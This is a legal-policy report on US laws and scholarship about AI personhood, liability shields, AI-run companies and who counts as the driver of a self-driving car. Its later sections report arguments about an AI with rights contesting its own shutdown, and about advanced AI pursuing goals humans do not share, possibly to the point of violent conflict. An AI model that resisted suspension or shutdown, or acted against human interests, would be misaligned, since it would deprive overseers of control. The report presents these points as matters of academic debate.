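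TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, opposes the bill. It told legislators that the liability provisions pose "an existential risk" to developers and that product liability law already covers defective design, according to the Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who supports the bill's general aim, disagreed that product liability law already covers this, because it generally does not apply to software that is not a tangible object. But he and TechNet both thought the bill's definition of AI was too broad, and Scott noted that it would include spellcheckers and satellite navigation. Claggett promised amendments. Ohio was not among the four states with a law when AI Frontiers wrote in September 2026. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it by the end of December.

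Oklahoma's House Bill 3546 resembles Idaho's law. According to BillTrack50, it would deny personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, while preserving the status of existing companies and other legal entities. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) that it would prevent anyone from using AI to "avoid accountability under our laws". The House passed it by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists the last action as its placement among the bills awaiting a floor vote on 21 April. The legislature's session ended in May, and Oklahoma was not among the states with such a law in September.

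Kentucky lawmaker Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, announced a proposal in September 2026 to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes the aim as ensuring that people cannot escape punishment just because they used AI to commit a crime. The proposal cannot yet have become law because Kentucky's legislature does not meet again until January 2027.

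Someone who deliberately uses software to commit fraud is already guilty of fraud, so a rule like Camuel's may change little. The Law Commission gives a harder example, in which a company's AI learns to mislead investors without any employee knowing. A rule about people who use AI to carry out crimes would probably not apply to that company, because nobody there set out to commit a crime.

| Law or bill | Position in December 2026 | AI personhood | AI sentience | Property and company roles | Responsibility for harm |
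|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Forbidden | No provision | No separate provision | No provision |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | AI excluded from the statutory definition of "person" | No provision | No separate provision | No provision |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | No public body may grant or recognise it | No provision | No separate provision | No provision |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 | AI excluded from the statutory definition of "person" | No provision | No separate provision | No provision |
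| Ohio HB 469 | Not enacted; lapses at the end of the year | Forbidden | Declares AI non-sentient | AI may not own property or manage companies | User or owner; developer or manufacturer for defects |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 | Passed the House; not enacted | Forbidden | No provision | No separate provision | No provision |
| Kentucky proposal | Announced for the 2027 session | Would confirm AI is not a person | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Would bar using AI as a shield from criminal liability |

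Support for these measures has become less partisan as their subject has moved from rivers and animals to machines. Liebman counts Republicans 162 to 5 in favour and Democrats 34 to 3 against across the Idaho and Utah votes, but Oklahoma's bill had Democratic co-sponsors and Tennessee's passed the House almost unanimously. The stated reasons have changed too. Nichols later told the law professor Sital Kalantry that Idaho wanted to protect "individual accountability", among other things (Kalantry, 2025, *Legal Personhood of Potential People*).

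### Why denying personhood does not decide who pays

Maynard told SAN, in *States rush to deny AI personhood*, that if AI is not a person, companies can't shift the blame for accidents onto it. A ban on AI personhood stops a company from arguing that its software is a separate legal person and the one to sue. But software was not a legal person before the bans, and hardly any company has tried that argument. The closest example is Air Canada's claim about its chatbot, which failed without such a ban.

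If the taxi had hit the cyclist in Idaho, the personhood law would only prevent her from suing the software. It would not help her decide whether to sue the software developer, the carmaker or the taxi firm, or show that any of them had been careless. If they had all taken reasonable care and the car had no defect, she might recover nothing, which would be consistent with the ban.

Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that a more useful question for legislators is whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Some states have not settled this, and the liability rules for products and services are very different. The answer would affect what an injured person has to prove, which the enacted personhood laws do not change.

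### Statutes about contracts and autonomous harm

American law had a rule for contracts made by software long before the current bills. In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, published the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and every state except New York has adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract between the people or companies that use them, even if no human knew about the deal or its terms.

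Despite the name, an electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The Act's drafters explained in their official comments that it is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also anticipated programs that learn from experience and change their own instructions, and suggested that courts could interpret the definition to take account of them. Pagallo argues more broadly that something can create rights and obligations for others without being a legal person. Enslaved people in Rome, whom the law treated as things, did business that bound their masters.

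The Act leaves many disputes to ordinary contract law. A person who mistakenly orders 100 items instead of 10 from an automated shop can sometimes cancel if the program gave no chance to correct the error. A business whose own program makes a foolish offer has no similar protection and must rely on the general law of mistake, as Quoine did in Singapore. The Act also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, so it does not help the injured cyclist.

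California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies when a claimant alleges that AI caused harm and sues someone who developed, modified or used it. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Kalantry describes the bill's purpose as preventing businesses from evading liability by blaming the AI's independent actions.

The law still lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and show that another person or company was at fault. In the taxi case, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the car chose to cross on red, but it could argue that the cyclist had also ignored a signal, that the remote assistant's guidance caused the mistake, or that the carmaker had fitted a faulty camera. The cyclist would still have to prove negligence or some other ground for liability, because the law does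 not make anyone automatically liable.

Foreseeability is likely to cause the most difficulty. A developer might argue that it tested the software thoroughly and could not have foreseen that the car would ignore a red light. That is close to saying that the AI acted on its own, but AB 316 allows the argument because it concerns what the developer could have known. The law's effect will depend on how strictly judges separate the two arguments. But if a defendant could have foreseen the danger and did nothing, the law removes an excuse that might have prolonged the case.

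### Whether the bans settle too much

Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that the state laws and bills are premature. Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But in a survey he cites, the median estimate among 582 AI researchers was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. None of the measures distinguishes present systems from future ones, has an expiry date or requires a scientific review.

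Rost would add a ten-year expiry date to a ban, so that legislators would have to vote again to keep it. Alternatively, a review could become mandatory if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the understanding of AI's mental states had materially changed. Rost compares this with Britain's standing committee on animal sentience, which advises Parliament as the science develops.

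The objection about science is strongest against bills like Ohio's, which would declare that AI is not sentient. AI Frontiers reports similar declarations in bills in Missouri and Wisconsin, though none of the three states had enacted one by September 2026. The objection is much weaker against the four enacted laws, which concern legal status, not consciousness. Cruelty laws already protect animals that are not legal persons.

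The enacted laws are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature can repeal or override them, and even Utah's instruction to its own legislature cannot prevent that. AI Frontiers warns that laws are hard to undo once passed, so an expiry date would still make some difference. For now, the laws mainly affect judges in Idaho and Utah, who can no longer recognise AI as a person even if a good reason appears, which might be moral or, as with the temple idols, practical.

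Sponsors reply that someone must remain accountable. Claggett told the Ohio Capital Journal that courts must be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Rost shares that concern and thinks an expiry date is compatible with accountability. California's law bars the defence without declaring anything about personhood or consciousness, which suggests that accountability does not require such a declaration. In Claggett's own bill, the clauses on owners, users and defective design would work just as well without the one on sentience.

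In addition to the point about accountability, Claggett argues that only humans are made in the image of God and that AI "will forever and always be non-sentient". A legislator who believes this would see no question for a scientific review to settle.

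## The arguments for and against making software a legal person

Scholars were debating whether software could be a legal person decades before Idaho ruled it out. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, divides the reasons for recognising a new legal person into two groups. Instrumental reasons are that personhood helps people do business and assign responsibility, as it does with companies. Inherent reasons are that some beings deserve recognition for their own sake. The two groups lead to different rights, because an AI recognised so that people can sue it needs money and a registered address, while one recognised because it can suffer might need protection from cruelty but no bank account.

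### Personhood as a way to hold someone responsible

The Law Commission does not recommend AI personhood, but the first reason it lists in favour is that personhood could fill liability gaps. In its example of the household robot, the makers may owe the injured infant's family nothing because they took every reasonable precaution. If the robot were a legal person with its own duty of care, the family could argue that the robot had been careless. They might also be able to sue its owner, who could be vicariously liable for that carelessness.

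A court would still have to decide how careful a robot must be. The Law Commission asks whether a reasonable human professional is the right comparison, since an AI may be better than a human at some parts of a job and worse at others. For example, a cleaning robot might always mark wet floors but mistake a baby for rubbish.

In the Law Commission's other example, a company's AI misleads investors without any employee knowing. If the AI were a person, a prosecutor could charge it directly. The prosecutor would have to prove that the AI knew its statements were false or was reckless about whether they were, and it is unclear how to prove what an AI knows. A conviction would also need a penalty, and Chesterman cites writers who would reprogram robot offenders or, in extreme cases, destroy them. But a regulator could order a company to correct or withdraw a faulty system without anyone convicting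 the system of a crime.

The Law Commission's other two reasons concern incentives. Separating developers from liability might encourage them to innovate, and an AI that could itself be liable might learn to avoid causing harm. These reasons conflict, because developers control an AI's training and would have less reason to train it to be careful if they were no longer liable for the harm it caused.

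Personhood might be more useful where an AI has no owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that raises money and pays its own server costs, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They see a similar problem with an AI built on open-source code from contributors around the world, because a claimant may be unable to trace the harm to any of them. They propose that a court could seize the AI's working capital or "arrest" its core software, much as courts arrest ships. The AI would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a public register or a cryptographic address, so that people could contact and sanction it. It would not need every other right of a person, and Leibo and colleagues describe one possible bundle as "sanctionability without suffrage".

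The comparison with ships is limited because a ship is a valuable object in one place, while software can exist in many copies. Seizing one copy may neither stop the others nor raise any money, so a court would do better to freeze the AI's bank account, if it has one. Truly ownerless systems may also be rare, because a dead person's property normally passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state. But an heir who has never heard of the AI, or an owner nobody can identify, is little help to an injured person.

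Lawrence Solum, an American legal theorist, made an early version of the accountability argument in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else. One objection is that a trustee must be able to compensate the beneficiary for mismanagement, and Solum answered that an AI trustee could carry insurance. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, credits Solum with establishing that the question was legitimate, but points out that the article predates modern machine learning and gives little practical guidance. Brensing also quotes Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's more recent suggestion that AI agents could be sued in their own name if they held assets a court could seize.

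### The AI's own interests, and human safety

Solum also asked whether an AI could claim constitutional rights for its own sake. He thought there would be good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved like one and cognitive science found that the processes behind its behaviour resembled those of a human mind. This argument concerns what people would owe the AI, so it would apply even to an AI that never harmed anyone. It gives no reason to make a taxi's software a legal person merely because the taxi hit a cyclist.

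Nobody knows how to establish whether an AI has experiences, so some writers compare the harm each possible mistake would do. Brensing argues that denying status to an AI that has interests could cause serious and irreversible suffering, while granting status to an AI that has none would mostly waste resources. He accepts that the second mistake would also be hard to undo, because the AI would by then have contracts, property and legal precedents in its favour. Chesterman thinks the case for inherent rights is not yet strong enough, and warns against what Neil Richards and William Smart call the "android fallacy", the assumption that a machine is a moral agent because it behaves sociably. Kurki's imaginary Robot Welfare Act illustrates how an AI that deserved protection might get it without personhood.

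Other scholars argue for AI rights mainly to protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect that an AI with human-level abilities would by default pursue goals that people do not share, which could lead to violent conflict. If the law gives such an AI nothing to lose and no lawful way to get what it wants, it has little reason to cooperate. Salib explains in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) that rights to make contracts, hold property and sue would make an attack on humanity less likely, because both sides could then gain more from trade than from fighting. The argument depends on whether the AI pursues goals and would respond to incentives, not on whether it is conscious.

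The argument therefore concerns future systems with far more independence than a taxi's software. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, 2024) objects that such speculation distracts from the harm companies are already causing with AI. The paper argues that the closest comparison to robot rights is corporate rights, which have helped owners of capital gain influence over politics and law at the expense of workers, consumers and voters.

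### How a software person could shield its makers

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant make the best-known objection to AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). In Brensing's summary, they argue that personhood would mainly let companies shift responsibility onto artificial entities. Chesterman cites them when discussing a self-driving car that is its own legal person. Its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for any damage, which would be "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing", since the injured cyclist could win her case against the taxi and collect nothing.

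Giving the software some money would help, but an entity with limited assets may still have too little reason to be careful. Suppose an AI delivery service has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and better monitoring would cut that chance to 0.2% at a cost of $50,000 a year. The monitoring would reduce the expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, from $100,000 a year to $20,000. This $80,000 reduction is more than the monitoring costs, so it is worth buying.

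A company with $10 million to lose would buy the monitoring, because it would otherwise bear the whole expected loss. If the service instead belongs to a separate legal entity that holds $1 million, the entity can lose only that amount, however much harm it causes. The monitoring would cut its expected liability from $10,000 a year to $2,000, so it would spend $50,000 to save $8,000 and would be better off financially without the monitoring. It would break even with $6.25 million to lose, because cutting the annual risk by 0.8 percentage points would then save $50,000.

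| What the entity can lose | Yearly saving in expected liability | Does it pay to buy the monitoring? | Unpaid after a $10 million accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $8,000 | No | $9 million |
| $6.25 million | $50,000 | Breaks even | $3.75 million |
| $10 million | $80,000 | Yes | Nothing |

Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a defendant with too few assets to pay a judgment. The calculation of whether to buy monitoring leaves out reputation, regulation and conscience, which might lead the people in charge to buy it anyway. The calculation applies even if the software doesn't care about money, because whoever sets the entity's budget faces the same figures.

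Ordinary companies can already use this shield. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man injured by a New York taxi sued a company that owned only two cabs and carried the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. He alleged that the company's main shareholder had divided a larger fleet among ten such companies. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make the shareholder personally liable, and that if the minimum insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. Supporters of AI personhood can fairly say that thinly funded defendants are an old problem, though it is an open question whether software persons would make it worse.

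### Many thin entities and one shared model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank gives two reasons to think they would (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Creating another AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner can divide a business among a great many of them. Many of those entities may also run on the same underlying model, so one defect could make them all fail at once.

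The delivery service example can show how splitting AI systems among separate entities increases expected harm. Suppose an owner has $10 million in total and ten AI systems, each with the same 1% risk of a $10 million accident. If one company owns all ten, it still has a financial reason to buy the monitoring for every system, because almost any accident would cost the company everything it has. If the owner instead puts each system in its own entity with $1 million, none of the entities has a financial reason to buy it. The expected harm is then five times as high, with the same money and the same systems. Zucca finds that even entities with a few systems each would keep most of the liability shield.

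Another difficulty is that systems sharing a model can all fail at once. If ten thousand delivery systems failed independently, about a hundred would have an accident each year, and an insurer could cover those accidents with premiums from all ten thousand. If they share a defect, there may be no accidents for years and then thousands in one week. The insurer cannot spread that loss, and no single deployer can do much to prevent it. The model's developer can, but Zucca calculates that current liability rules make it pay for only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause.

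Zucca compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The AI developer is like the lender because it knows most about the quality of what it has passed on. The victims are like the investors, except that they never chose to take the risk and cannot demand a better price for taking on more of it. Regulators generally make lenders keep at least 5% of a securitisation's risk, though that rule has a different purpose. Zucca concludes that an AI developer would have to bear nearly all the losses that deployers could not pay. If nobody could observe how much safety work the developer did, it would have to bear the full harm its defects caused.

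### Insurance, minimum capital and the owner's money

Legislators could require every AI entity to carry insurance, as most countries do for cars. If the delivery service had to buy $10 million of cover, a fair premium would be about $100,000 a year without the monitoring and $20,000 with it, plus the insurer's costs. Spending $50,000 on monitoring would then save the entity $80,000 in premiums, however little it owned. This works well if the insurer can check that the monitoring is in place and reduces accidents. If it can't, the premium will be the same with or without the monitoring, and the entity will again have no reason to pay for safety.

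The required cover also has to be large enough. The taxi company in *Walkovszky* had all the insurance the law required. Insurers may refuse to cover a defect that could affect thousands of customers at once, or may limit how much they pay. Insurance therefore helps more with the problem of splitting than with the problem of the shared model.

A minimum capital rule would make each entity hold enough of its own money, which in the delivery example means at least $6.25 million. A regulator could calculate that figure only by knowing the chance of an accident and how much the monitoring reduced it. If the rule required less capital from smaller businesses, an owner could split the business until each part needed very little. If it required $6.25 million from every entity, splitting would be expensive, but so would starting a small and fairly harmless AI business.

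Zucca also raises a problem with capital rules borrowed from insurance regulation, which may require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. Suppose a shared defect has a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster each year. The disaster falls within the 0.5% of years that the rule does not cover, so a developer that cut the probability to 0.04% might not be rewarded with a lower capital requirement.

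The remaining option is to let injured people recover damages from the owner. Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they usually require fraud or some other abuse. A legislature could go further and make owners liable whenever an AI entity cannot pay. Zucca would add up liability across all entities under common control. He would also make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for those defects.

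Letting claimants recover in full from owners removes the liability shield, but also much of the reason for personhood. If the owner always pays, the law could instead put the duty on the owner's company from the start, as several proposals for AI agents would do, and the claimant could sue the company. Personhood might still give her a registered name to put on the claim. It would help most with an AI that has no owner, but she would then have no owner to recover from, so any insurance or capital would have to be in place before the owner disappeared.

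### Companies run by software

An AI might not need a new kind of personhood if it could control an ordinary company. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, proposed a way to do this with a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can largely write its rules themselves. Someone forms an LLC and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides. The founder transfers the AI to the company and then resigns as its only member. If the company survives without members, the AI controls a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue. The software itself would still not be a legal person, but the practical difference might be small.

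This plan may not work, because some LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and it is unclear whether the operating agreement can override that rule. John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company, as he and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, recall in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). But Patibanda-Sanchez told a state commission that an AI probably could not start an LLC in Delaware because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology.

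Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, replied to Bayern in 2017 that states should close the route if it is open. Brensing summarises the reply as arguing that companies controlled by algorithms would help people evade responsibility, make illegal business easier and weaken democratic control. Brensing thinks later rules requiring companies to disclose the humans who own or control them have partly addressed these problems. The US Treasury weakened that protection in March 2025 by exempting companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

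Courts have considered a related question about organisations run by code, known as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). People typically hold digital tokens that let them vote on what a DAO does, and programs on a blockchain carry out many of the decisions. Many DAOs never registered as companies. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users of a cryptocurrency service sued after a hacker stole their money. A federal court in California held that they had plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership and that holders of its voting tokens were partners. Each partner in a general partnership is personally liable for its debts.

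Another California federal court reached a similar conclusion in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). It let claims proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly helped run the DAO, but dismissed those against a fourth because the complaint didn't allege enough involvement. Both rulings were based on unproven allegations. In a separate case in 2023, after Ooki DAO did not defend itself, a judge treated it as a "person" under the federal commodities statute because it was an unincorporated association, and ordered it to pay a penalty of about $640,000.

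In these cases the judges focused on the people who used the code to do business together, and some of those people faced more liability than shareholders would have. That gives the members of a DAO a strong reason to register. Wyoming has allowed DAOs to become LLCs since 2021, which limits their members' liability, and several states now recognise businesses governed through blockchain software (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The rulings would help less against Bayern's company, which has registered and has no members to pursue.

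Delaware is considering a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would direct the business, but the company would be the legal person. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reports that each AIC would have one member, either a human or an organisation, who must keep it adequately capitalised. The member would lose limited liability by underfunding the company or using it for fraud or wilful violations of the law. AICs could operate only in a trial overseen by a committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice.

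Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue in a Fortune op-ed (2026) that a legal form for AI would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". But Spotlight Delaware quotes a supporter of the plan who describes the liability shield as the incentive for companies to join the trial. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the injured person gets a company to sue while the owner's other assets are normally safe. Her protection depends largely on what counts as adequate capital. If a judge decides that only after an accident, the owner, like the company, may turn out to have no money.

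Quinn reports that the proposal was still a draft in mid-November 2026 and would exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law many records that companies give to regulators. In October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to the state's governor asking for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

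Brensing's own proposal uses two companies under existing European law. An AI would run the day-to-day business of an operating company, which could hold assets and make contracts. A human with a legal duty to act properly would control a holding company that owns and directs the operating company. The holding company could veto the AI's decisions or shut it down, and would bear ultimate liability. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus, where one company can serve as the director of another. Auditors would check the business every year, and violations such as a breach of criminal law would trigger immediate suspension. Half of the net profits would pay for research, legal work and political campaigning on AI governance and the possible recognition of artificial entities.

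Brensing replies to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that their objection applies to personhood that replaces human accountability, while his structure keeps a human in control. An injured person could sue the operating company without first working out which developer or supplier was at fault, and could pursue the holding company if someone had misused the structure to avoid legal obligations.

The weak point is the holding company's liability. A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, so unless the holding company promises in advance to pay, an operating company with $1 million would face the same incentives as any other entity with $1 million. The holding company may also have limited liability and few assets. Brensing also mentions a similar proposal by other authors, in which one company would own an AI model and each use of the model would have its own separate assets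 and liabilities. That could limit the owner's losses, but it is close to the splitting that worries Zucca.

Chesterman accepts that companies could be created for AI systems if any limit on liability is transparent and follows ordinary company law. More broadly, he thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but none has to and none should for now. Software already makes contracts without being a legal person. He would rather require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and enough money set aside to pay for harm.

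### Rights and the off-switch

If an AI had a right to go on existing, it might be able to challenge a decision to turn it off. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark have raised this worry. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law could recognise some future AI systems as persons and still require each of them to have an off-switch.

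Alexander and Simon distinguish natural persons, whose basic rights the state recognises but does not create, from corporate persons, which the state creates and can dissolve. An AI with only a company's rights would pose no new problem, because dissolving a company is already a kind of off-switch. The difficult case is an AI that qualifies as a natural person, perhaps because it is sentient and can govern itself. They think today's language models don't qualify, and they neither support nor oppose building systems that would.

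For such an AI, Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch from a kill-switch. An off-switch suspends the system and stores its state and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it can resume later, while a kill-switch destroys it. Courts already balance individual liberty against public safety when the state quarantines people, holds them before trial or commits them to hospital against their will. Alexander and Simon would apply the same rules to suspending an AI, with periodic or continual safety reviews, and they find that permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They add that an AI with rights might be more willing to accept suspension than one that expected its owner to delete it.

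Under quarantine, officials can often isolate a dangerous patient first and hold a hearing afterwards. Suspending software would sometimes have to work the same way, because requiring a hearing every time would be far too slow for software that can act in seconds. But suspension is reversible only if someone might eventually restart the system. An AI too dangerous ever to run again could stay in storage indefinitely, which for the AI may be little better than deletion.

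Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting personhood to frontier AI would be unjustified and disastrous. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. They hold that an AI could qualify for a human being's rights only if it had a unified, lasting consciousness that included strongly positive and negative experiences. They think the architecture of current systems makes consciousness unlikely. They also argue that even a conscious system might lack a single lasting self, because frontier systems increasingly resemble swarms.

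This is also a practical problem for Alexander and Simon. If a thousand copies of one model are working on a task together, a court would have to decide whether they are a thousand persons, one person or none before it could say whose right to exist was at stake. Depending on the answer, suspending 999 of the copies might be trivial or might amount to mass detention.

Hoel and Aguirre also oppose giving AI the narrower rights of a company. They regard almost any rights for AI as a slippery slope towards a "rights monster" that takes power from humans, and they cite Delaware's plan as a step in that direction. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, expects companies, individuals and AI systems themselves to press for personhood soon. He and Aguirre would keep every AI system under the control of a natural person, register it, and make its decisions readable in court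 so that nobody could use it to avoid liability. They would also design AI systems to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

A slippery slope argument holds only if the first step makes the next one likely. Companies have existed for centuries without gaining the right to vote or marry, which counts against the idea that legal rights inevitably expand. But humans have always run those companies, whereas machine-run companies could grow rich and lobby for further rights without any human director having to agree. Alexander and Simon are right that a government could lawfully dissolve such companies, but it might hesitate if they employed many of its citizens and paid much of its tax.

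## Who counts as the driver in American self-driving law

American traffic codes require "the driver" or "the operator" to stop at red lights, carry a licence and stay at the scene of a crash. The people who wrote them assumed that every moving car had a human in control, so they seldom said so. When a taxi with nobody in the front seats runs a red light, someone has to work out who or what broke the rule.

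If a state passes no new law, its general definitions determine who counts as the driver. The official comments on the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a model statute that states may adopt, warn that these definitions tend to be broad. An occupant, the owner and the manufacturer might all face enforcement over the same journey. Other old rules also fit badly. For example, a ban on leaving a vehicle unattended could make it an offence to send an empty self-driving taxi to a customer.

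Traditionally, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers and write most of the rules of the road. Congress had passed no law on self-driving vehicles by July 2026, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). The definitions that matter to a police officer are therefore in state statutes, although the best-known answer to who counts as the driver came from a federal agency.

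### The 2016 letter to Google

In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how the federal vehicle standards would apply to a car it was designing with no steering wheel or pedals. Many of those standards mention the driver, whom federal regulations defined as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". Google suggested that "driver" might have no meaning for its car, or might mean the self-driving system or whoever sat in the left front seat.

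For the purposes of its reply of 4 February 2016, NHTSA (2016) treated the self-driving system as the driver. No occupant could steer the car, so the agency identified the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was driving it. It described the system as "an item of motor vehicle equipment".

The interpretation helped Google with some requirements. Where a standard required the driver to be able to reach certain controls or see behind the car, Google could in principle give the controls and camera images to the computer instead of a passenger.

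But the system could not meet every rule written for drivers. The brake standard required a "foot control", and NHTSA noted that the system had no feet or hands. The tests for rear-view mirrors depend on the position of the driver's eyes, and the system had no eyes either. Even where a computer could plainly do the job, the agency had no test to confirm that a control was "operable by" software or that a warning light was "visible to" it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards, so the agency would not accept that the car complied without a test. It suggested that Google apply for exemptions while it considered rewriting the standards.

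NHTSA also limited the interpretation to the facts Google had described and said it might change it if new facts emerged. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) reported that Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met federal standards. The letter did not address compensation or whom an officer should ticket when a driverless taxi runs a red light, which are mainly matters of state law.

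### The person who starts the system, or the system itself

By late 2021, 29 states had a statute or a governor's order on automated driving, according to *Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Nowakowski and Henneman, 2019), an updated survey for Montana's legislators. Some of these measures only set up study groups. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describe defining who is responsible for a vehicle's operation as an important step for states to consider. The states that have defined this responsibility assign it differently.

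Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is in that seat, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Someone in the driver's seat using a Level 3 system is therefore the operator, even while the car drives itself.

Several people might fit that description in the case of the taxi that hit the cyclist. The passenger tapped a button to start the ride, the taxi firm put the car into service and sent it to her, and the developer wrote the software that starts driving when both have happened. The taxi firm seems the best candidate, because it decides when and where the car may drive itself, and a company can be a "person" under the code. But if the developer's servers send out the cars, the taxi firm could argue that the developer engaged the system. The remote assistant is a poor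 candidate, since she only advised a system that was already running.

Under section 316.85 of Florida's statutes, the automated driving system, when engaged, "shall be deemed to be the operator" of the vehicle, whether or not anyone is inside. Several other states have similar wording. This wording means no one can argue that a passenger or remote assistant was operating a driverless taxi. But if the taxi runs a red light, its legal operator is a collection of computers and code, so the officer needs some other provision to fine anyone who can pay.

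According to the National Academies, a 2017 Arizona bill would have deemed a person not to be operating a vehicle while authorised AI software was driving it. Arizona did not enact the bill.

### A company that volunteers to be the driver

The Uniform Act makes a company the driver. A company, or another legal person, declares to the state that it is the "automated-driving provider" for certain vehicles, and then designates each of them. While the system is driving, the provider is "the exclusive driver". This is the clearest American version of a company-as-operator rule, which makes the company behind the software answer for the driving as if it had driven the car itself. The Act's drafters thought companies would be the real drivers of automated vehicles, rather than the people inside or the computers.

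Companies have a commercial reason to volunteer as providers. The owner of an automated vehicle cannot register it unless a provider has designated it, and few people would buy a car they could not use on public roads.

A provider must have taken a substantial part in developing an automated driving system, sent NHTSA a safety self-assessment of the system, or registered with NHTSA as a maker of vehicles or vehicle equipment. It must also state, under penalty of perjury, that it can carry out the role and that there is sufficient evidence that the system can obey the state's traffic rules. It appoints a state agency to receive legal papers on its behalf, so an injured person can start a lawsuit without tracing the company to another state or country.

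The Uniform Law Commission gives two examples. Company X builds automated cars and sells them to the public. The buyers own and register the cars, but Company X is the driver whenever the system is on. Company Y buys ordinary cars, converts them and runs them as taxis, so it is both the owner and the driver. In the cyclist's case, whichever of the three firms had made the declaration would count as the driver that ran the red light. The police could look up that firm's name without knowing who wrote the software.

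The Act requires the provider to take "reasonable steps" to comply with the rules of the road, so a company does not break the law merely by building a car that can cross a double yellow line when safety requires it. The Act also makes the provider responsible for any violation. The taxi's provider is therefore responsible for running the red light even if its engineers took every reasonable step.

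Under the Act, automated operation continues until a human driver deliberately ends it, so a passenger does not become the driver if the system shuts down in the middle of a junction. If a human grabs the wheel to avoid a crash the system was about to cause, the comments suggest treating the provider as the driver until the danger has passed or the crash has happened. The remote assistant's advice about the roadworks did not end automated operation, so it did not change who was driving.

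The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed much of the Act but advised states not to adopt it without changes. In *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, CEI objected, among other things, that the qualifications for providers would restrict fleet owners and managers. The drafters did mention fleet operators and insurers as possible providers, but an insurer that had never worked on a driving system would probably struggle to qualify.

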